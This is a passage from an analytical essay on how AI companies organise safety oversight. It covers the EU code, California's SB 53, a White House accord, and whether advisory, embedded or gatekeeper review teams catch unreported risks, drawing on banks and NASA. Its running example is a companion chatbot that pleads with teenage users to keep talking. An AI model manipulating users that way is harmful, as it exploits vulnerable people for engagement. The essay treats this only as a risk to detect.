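These protections preserve whatever power a team already has but don't add to it, so an advisory team with a secure budget and a direct line to the board still has no authority to block a launch.

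### What the EU code asks of companies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

In that chapter, signatories commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The four responsibilities are overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. These correspond closely to the board and the three lines.

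The code also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance. A board committee or another independent body provides oversight. Executives who run research or products own the risk. At least one other executive, who must not be responsible for research or product development, supports and monitors their work. Internal or external auditors provide assurance.

The separation between executives gives a safety team some independence, because its most senior manager has no product to ship. Signatories also commit to providing enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. A team in Superalignment's position could cite this commitment when managers turned down its requests, although they could still disagree about how much is enough.

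The code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they can let the chief executive make that judgement. The code also does not require a company to get its board's consent before removing the monitoring executive.

The code gives several examples of a healthy risk culture, one of which is not retaliating against workers who give the competent authorities information about systemic risks. It also expects signatories to bring in independent external evaluators in many cases. A company may therefore need its staff to talk to an evaluator, but the retaliation example is about what they tell the authorities.

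### Whistle-blowers in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, protects individuals on any team who report dangers, but only if their jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers many frontier safety researchers and probably excludes most product engineers.

Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The pleading chatbot would not qualify, and the engineer who wrote its instructions would probably not be a protected employee anyway.

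The law also limits who can receive a protected report. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers. The statute also includes managers with authority over the employee and other protected employees who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is none of these, so a researcher who took a concern there could not rely on this part of SB 53, even if the concern was serious and the company had hired METR to investigate.

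Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the person who made a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and that officers and directors receive quarterly summaries. A manager therefore cannot stop a safety researcher's report from reaching the board. However, a launch could happen before the next quarterly summary, and the directors have no duty to delay it.

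Employees who sue successfully can recover attorney's fees, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. If an employee shows that protected reporting probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule could decide a dispute in which the employer cites a breach of trust and the employee cites safety.

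SB 53 does not give any team a say over launches. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and use of outside assessors, but they can design the governance themselves.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. SpaceX replaces xAI in the later announcements.

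Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors

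The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord's wording on the internal team is fairly strong. Companies are to "empower" the team to ensure that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). To ensure this, the team would need the power to hold back a model until any issues were fixed. But the accord does not spell out such a power, or protect the team's budget or its members' jobs.

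In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

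The December commitment requires that the team exist, but it is weaker than the September wording because a team can monitor a model without being able to get anything fixed. The board committee could matter more, because it gives the team and the auditors someone besides the chief executive to report to. However, the accord lets each company decide how much its committee can do.

The auditors assess whether the controls operate as intended. They could find decoupling, such as a required test that staff routinely skip, but they are less likely to find a danger that the controls were never meant to catch. For example, an auditor could confirm that every product team had filled in its intake form correctly without learning that the form had no question about emotional dependence.

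Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair when companies hire their own assessors. The December commitments also set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its year-end deadlines with a team of two, a published roadmap and a signed contract with an auditor who has not yet examined a model.

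## Which model catches the risks that nobody reports?

Researchers have not answered this question directly. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of 161 studies of responsible AI work in companies describes none that compared consultancy, embedded and gatekeeper teams by the harms they caught. One of the studies might make this comparison in passing, but Deng and colleagues would probably have mentioned such a useful result. Any answer therefore rests on indirect evidence, some of it from banks and NASA, where people have argued about independent reviewers for much longer.

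### Why nobody has made the comparison

Most of the studies used methods that could not have answered this question. Interviews were by far the most common method, with 27 people on average, and people in interviews report only what they remember and are willing to tell. Very few researchers watched people at work, where they might see a product team leave something out, or ran controlled experiments, which are the best way to show that one model works better than another.

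To compare team structures, a researcher needs to know each company's structure and the harms its products later caused. But researchers often get access by promising not to name the company, so a reader who learns that "a large technology company" has a launch committee cannot look up its later scandals. Two papers may also describe the same company without anyone noticing, so ten studies may cover fewer than ten companies.

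People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI usually care about it, so their product teams may report more risks than average under any structure. Confidentiality agreements can also keep employees from describing harms that reviewers found and fixed before launch, even when they feel free to complain about deadlines. A comparison of the three models would have to count those successes.

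Even a researcher with full access would struggle to count the harms that reviewers missed, because those that users also never noticed leave no record. Suppose one company's reviewers caught 40 harms last year and another's caught 10. The company with 40 may have better reviewers or just worse products.

The existing studies also cover some kinds of company much better than others. Of the 161 papers, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most deal with older predictive systems rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues ask researchers to study developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found that formal review boards for algorithms remain fairly rare and that those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process, so there may be few real gatekeepers to study.

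### From a risk to a fix

Without data, it still helps to set out what each model has to get right. A risk has to pass through several steps before anyone stops it:

risks stopped = risks present × share that reach the team × share recognised × share acted on

A risk reaches the responsible AI team when the team gets evidence of it, for example when a specialist opens the chatbot's conversation logs. The team recognises the risk when somebody realises that the evidence points to a harm. The company acts on the risk by fixing the product or holding it back.

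Here is the chain for 100 risks, with invented figures:

| | Consultancy | Embedded | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper, if product teams hide more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reach the team | 30 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Recognised | 24 | 48 | 35 | 14 |
| Stopped | 10 | 24 | 28 | 11 |

The figures follow from what each team can see and do. Advisers hear about few risks but recognise 80% of them, since a product team that books a meeting usually explains its worry. An embedded specialist has access to far more risks but recognises 60%, because nobody has labelled many of them as problems, and she gets half of those she recognises fixed. Gatekeepers recognise 70% of the risks that reach them and use their veto to get 80% of those fixed.

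On these figures the gatekeepers stop 28 risks, slightly more than the embedded specialist. But if only 20 risks reach them, they recognise 14 and, with the same veto, stop 11, which is less than half as many as the embedded specialist and barely more than the advisers. The gatekeepers stop fewer risks than the embedded specialist once fewer than 43 of the 100 reach them, because 43 × 0.7 × 0.8 is about 24, the number the specialist stops.

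The chain also gives every risk equal weight, which makes a team that finds many small problems look better than it should. Most people would rather stop one chatbot from encouraging self-harm than remove twenty rude error messages.

Multiplying the shares is valid because each one is a share of what survived the previous step. But changing one share may also change the others. A specialist who gets twice as many logs has half as much time for each. The risks that product teams volunteer are also probably easier to recognise than the ones they leave out, so a committee that starts to receive the harder ones may recognise a smaller share.

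In *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, Kaplan and Mikes (2016) write that they have studied many man-made disasters and repeatedly found that decision-makers had warning signs but did not act on them. They conclude that identifying risks is a smaller problem than acting on them. If that holds for AI, a company should focus on giving reviewers authority, and the gatekeeper model looks much better.

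This is partly true. Google's reviewers knew about Bard's faults, and OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update. But people who investigate a disaster look for warnings, and journalists mostly hear about launches from someone who knew of the problem, so both are likely to find cases in which somebody knew. Kaplan and Mikes also cite research showing that at least one line manager typically had the crucial information, but that manager could be the one who left it off the intake form. In that case the company failed to act on information that one of its managers had, but its reviewers never learned of the risk.

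### Does a veto make people hide things?

Because gatekeepers can stop a launch, a product manager has a reason to tell them less, but also a reason to fix problems before they review the product. Either response would reduce the number of risks that gatekeepers hear about, the first by withholding risks and the second by removing them.

The evidence that people hide risks is mostly about being judged in general, rather than about vetoes. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe a year-long assessment of responsible AI at a multinational company. They found that people were more open when the assessors presented it as a chance to learn, and they warn that people may become defensive if they feel they are being audited. The facilitators of Google's ethics workshops had a similar experience, although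 neither they nor the assessors could block anything. A veto probably makes people more guarded, but some would still hold back without one.

There is also indirect evidence for earlier preparation. Many of the papers in the literature review by Deng and colleagues suggest that companies write internal policies, create posts and set money aside when they expect regulation, even before anyone can enforce it. Product teams might respond to an expected launch review in the same way, and some ethics staff say they do. But a team can prepare by improving the product or by improving only the paperwork. Deng and colleagues call the second "symbolic compliance", a form of decoupling.

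The most encouraging case comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages uncrewed missions. JPL lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one of them to a navigation error caused by engineers using English units instead of metric ones. According to Kaplan and Mikes, its risk staff had concentrated on quality checklists and overlooked such mistakes. JPL then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran aerospace engineer, as chief system engineer. He asked each project to list everything risky at the start, make a plan for each item and track how the plan changed.

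Lee's risk staff helped decide whether to approve or veto new projects and made a final recommendation before launch. This does not seem to have silenced the engineers, because the laboratory knew most of a mission's risks by the end of the first project meeting. But the engineers would have found it hard to bluff reviewers who were experts and could challenge them on technical details. They also stood to lose their own spacecraft if they hid a fault. The chatbot's product manager, by contrast, may meet her target because teenagers stay up talking to it. Kaplan and Mikes also chose organisations whose risk programmes had lasted at least five years with support from senior leaders, so they were unlikely to find staff whom a veto had frightened into silence.

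Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI companies. A plausible guess is that a product team fixes the problems it expects reviewers to find and hides the ones it expects them to miss. If so, the effect of a veto depends on whether reviewers can check the product themselves. If the committee can talk to the chatbot, the product manager has a reason to remove the pleading before the review, rather than just wording her form carefully as she might if the committee read only the form.

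### The record at banks

For decades, banks have employed specialists to restrain their own traders, and the banks' losses are public. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies that owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk function on six facts. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with finance experience and whether it met more often than average.

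They compared these scores with tail risk, defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk was typically 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower in the following year, depending on the statistical method. That would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

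These differences in share prices are modest, but they are evidence about outcomes, which the AI studies lack. Their cause is harder to establish, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its chief risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster. But the link with tail risk remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanent culture cannot explain it. After further tests, they concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not entirely explain the result, but they still describe cause and effect as very difficult to separate.

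The scores mostly measure the status of the people in charge of risk. They do not measure whether a risk officer could refuse a trade or sat among the traders, so they are not enough to choose between a gatekeeper and an embedded specialist. They do suggest that appointing a risk officer is easier than giving one high status. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did, but in 2009 only 43.5% had one among their five best-paid executives.

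Two banks can also give their risk staff the same formal position and get different results. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years, studying how the managers built personal connections with decision-makers and how they made and adapted tools. The researchers concluded that the tools were central to winning decision-makers' attention. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo describe two British banks, Saxon and Anglo, whose risk groups had equal formal influence. Saxon's group did critical work throughout the bank, but few people at Anglo noticed its group outside the group's areas of expertise. The researchers attribute the difference to four skills, which they call trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation.

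Building a useful tool also gives risk staff a way to learn about risks. If product teams use a responsible AI team's testing software because it helps them find bugs, the responsible AI team may see test results that nobody would have reported on a form. But the evidence comes from only two banks, and influencing managers is not the same as preventing losses.

### The Columbia board's recommendation

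The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff in NASA's shuttle programme were supposed to provide "checks and balances" but did not speak up about the foam strikes.

The board wanted to take some decisions away from the programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason in a news report by Graham Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In its executive summary, as published by Spaceflight Now, the board said a safer organisation would have an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers. Requirements are the conditions a shuttle must meet before it flies, and a waiver lets it fly without meeting one. The board also called for an independent safety organisation with line authority over all levels of safety oversight, so that safety staff would answer to the head of safety.

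Unlike an ordinary launch veto, this arrangement also lets the outside authority decide what counts as normal. For the companion chatbot, an independent group would set a rule that the product must let users leave at once, and the product team would need that group's permission to break it. Each request would leave a record. If the chatbot gradually moved from asking users to stay once, to asking twice, to pleading, the team would need a series of waivers, and somebody outside the team would see all of them.

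The weakness is that the group has to write the rule first. Engineers could specify in advance that nothing should hit the shuttle, but few people writing rules for a chatbot would think to forbid it from pleading. The board also reasoned from the failures of one agency, which gave it strong evidence that NASA's existing arrangement did not work but weaker evidence that its own proposal would.

AI companies differ from banks and NASA in two relevant ways. First, a bank that takes too much risk loses its own money, and its share price provides a daily measurement. When a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, the harm falls on them, and the company's figures may improve. A bank's risk officer can therefore appeal to the chief executive's own interests more easily than a responsible AI specialist can. Second, shuttle flights are rare and have an obvious moment of launch, while a software company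 may change its product several times a week. Independent reviewers could examine every flight, but they would have to choose which software updates to examine, and would again need a way to know which ones mattered.

### How each model handles each kind of unreported risk

The table rates each model, with only its basic powers, against the three kinds of unreported risk.

| | Consultancy | Embedded | Gatekeeper |
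|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen it | Poor, unless a question prompts someone to look | Good, if the specialist has time to search | Poor, unless reviewers test the product themselves |
| Thought irrelevant | Fair, if the right engineer is at the meeting | Good, because people mention it in passing | Fair, if a factual question covers it |
| Kept back | Poor, because the person hiding it decides whether to meet | Fair, because it is harder to hide from someone who reads the logs | Poor, if reviewers depend on the form |

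These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested. On the available evidence, the embedded model has the best chance of discovering an unreported risk of any kind, because it is the only one in which the specialist routinely sees things the product team did not select for her. The size of this advantage depends on the specialist, since a full-time tester should find much more than a part-time champion.

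The embedded model's advantage in detecting risks is smallest when someone is hiding them, and these are also the risks that an embedded specialist is least able to stop. She may discover more risks than a gatekeeper would but prevent fewer of them.

The consultancy model does not have the best chance in any row, but it is still worth considering. It is cheap, and a workshop can include people an embedded specialist rarely meets, such as a junior engineer in another office. It makes most sense for products where a missed risk would do little damage. The model relies on the product team to ask for help, which would be hard to defend for an AI companion for teenagers.

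### Mixed structures

A company could combine an embedded specialist's access with a gatekeeper's authority. In the invented example, 80 risks would reach the specialist, who would recognise 48. If a committee used its veto to get 80% of those fixed, the company would stop about 38, more than under any single model.

Colleagues may start to treat the specialist as an informer. If they become careful around her and only 50 risks reach her, the company stops 50 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24, the same number as with an embedded specialist and no committee. On these figures, the combination is therefore worth having unless she misses more than three-eighths of the risks she used to see.

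In the financial companies that Kaplan and Mikes studied, experienced risk managers worked inside the business and advised it continuously, while a separate central group checked compliance. The chief risk officer at Saxon had inherited a group that wrote its criticisms after the event and was "so independent as to be totally irrelevant". Separating the two roles makes embedded managers less threatening to talk to, because they don't hold the veto, and makes the central group harder to win over, because it doesn't share the business's targets.

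A company would still have to decide what the embedded specialist must pass on. If she decides case by case, each report looks like a betrayal, and the head of the group can pressure her not to make it. A rule that everyone knows in advance would help. It might require her to report any behaviour that keeps a user under 18 in a conversation after they have tried to leave. Colleagues could talk to her about anything else without starting a formal review.

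Jafari Meimandi and colleagues assessed a large company that was trying to combine central and local control. It had more than 50 business units, in retail, hospitality and other sectors, and each ran its own data systems and made its own decisions about AI. The paper does not name the company, but five of its nine authors work at LVMH, the luxury goods group. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the researchers interviewed staff and read documents about systems such as product recommendations and sales forecasts.

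Headquarters had issued a responsible AI charter that applied to every unit, but it was still working out how to check compliance. Units interpreted the charter in their own ways, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions. There was often no single route for escalating a risky project. When something went wrong after launch, a unit might deal with it alone, and the other units would learn nothing from it. In a company organised like this, one unit could discover that its chatbot pleads with users, and another could still build a chatbot with the same fault.

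The paper proposes a three-layer structure called ARGO (Adaptive RAI Governance). Headquarters sets minimum standards, including templates, defined responsibilities and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses. A central advisory team provides tools and training. The business units apply these, monitor their own systems and report incidents. The paper recommends putting "visibility over control", meaning that the company should know where it uses AI, who evaluates it and how.

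That principle is the most useful part for finding unreported risks, because a central team can't ask about a system it has never heard of. The rest of the structure depends on self-reporting. The units apply the checklist and decide what counts as an incident, and the proposal doesn't give the central team a veto or its own access to their systems. The researchers did not test ARGO or see any code or system data. Midway through, they began asking for written answers before interviews so that more people could take part. This was a sensible way to save time, but it meant they started from something like an intake form.

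With more layers of review, each person can also more easily assume that a colleague has already checked a product. A company that mixes the models therefore needs to name the person who will try to end a conversation with the chatbot.

### Finding risks without a report

Under any of the models, a company can add methods for learning about risks that don't depend on the product team volunteering information. Each method addresses a different part of the problem.

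**An inventory** lists every AI system the company runs. If teams register their own systems, the list will omit any they forget or prefer not to mention. Central staff can fill the gaps by comparing the list with records that teams cannot avoid creating, such as payments for computing power or requests to an outside company's model. Reviewers would learn from an inventory that the companion chatbot exists and serves teenagers, but not how it behaves.

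Reviewers can catch risks that nobody reports if they have direct access to the product. They need accounts like those of ordinary users, test versions, and logs that the product team has not selected. Goldman Sachs similarly kept its traders from controlling how their risks were measured. Its controllers had the final say on what the traders' holdings were worth, so a trader could not hide a loss by choosing a generous valuation. Kaplan and Mikes, who interviewed two of the bank's senior executives, report that the bank turned to its own daily valuations of subprime holdings when losses became far more frequent than its statistical models had predicted.

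A responsible AI team has no ready signal like a market price, so its members have to decide what to measure. They can guess better if they know the product team's targets. A reviewer who learns that the chatbot group wants longer conversations can test what happens when users try to end one, even if no form mentions that risk. But reading real conversations between teenagers and a companion chatbot is a serious intrusion, so reviewers should start with simulated users and look at real logs only under strict limits. As a result, they may miss behaviour that appears after months of use.

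Random audits are the best defence against a team that hides things, because the team cannot avoid selection by describing its product as harmless. Auditors have to test the product as well as check its paperwork. If a company audits 10% of its products each year, a product with a hidden problem has a 10% chance of being audited in one year and a 27% chance over three. That may be too low to discourage anyone. If hiding a risk saves a product manager six weeks, and delay is all she cares about, getting caught would have to delay her by more than 60 weeks to deter her. A company could audit products for children more often, or make deliberate concealment count heavily in appraisals. It would have to treat honest oversights gently, or people would have a reason not to look for problems.

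Random selection also lets a company estimate how many harmful products its forms miss. Suppose product teams have rated 1,000 products as low risk, and auditors test 50 of them at random and find serious harms in four. The best estimate is that 8% of the low-risk products, or about 80, have serious harms. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but even 2% would mean about 20 harmful products that no reviewer would otherwise have examined. The real number may be higher, because auditors can only count the harms they recognise.

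People outside the product team may also have noticed something. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now use customer service complaints in their audits. Data labelers are another possible source, though they often work for outside vendors under tight deadlines and have few ways to report a problem in their instructions to anyone who could fix it. A contractor who rates the chatbot's conversations might have seen it plead hundreds of times. She has no launch to protect, but the responsible AI team would have to give her a way to report it and read what she sends.
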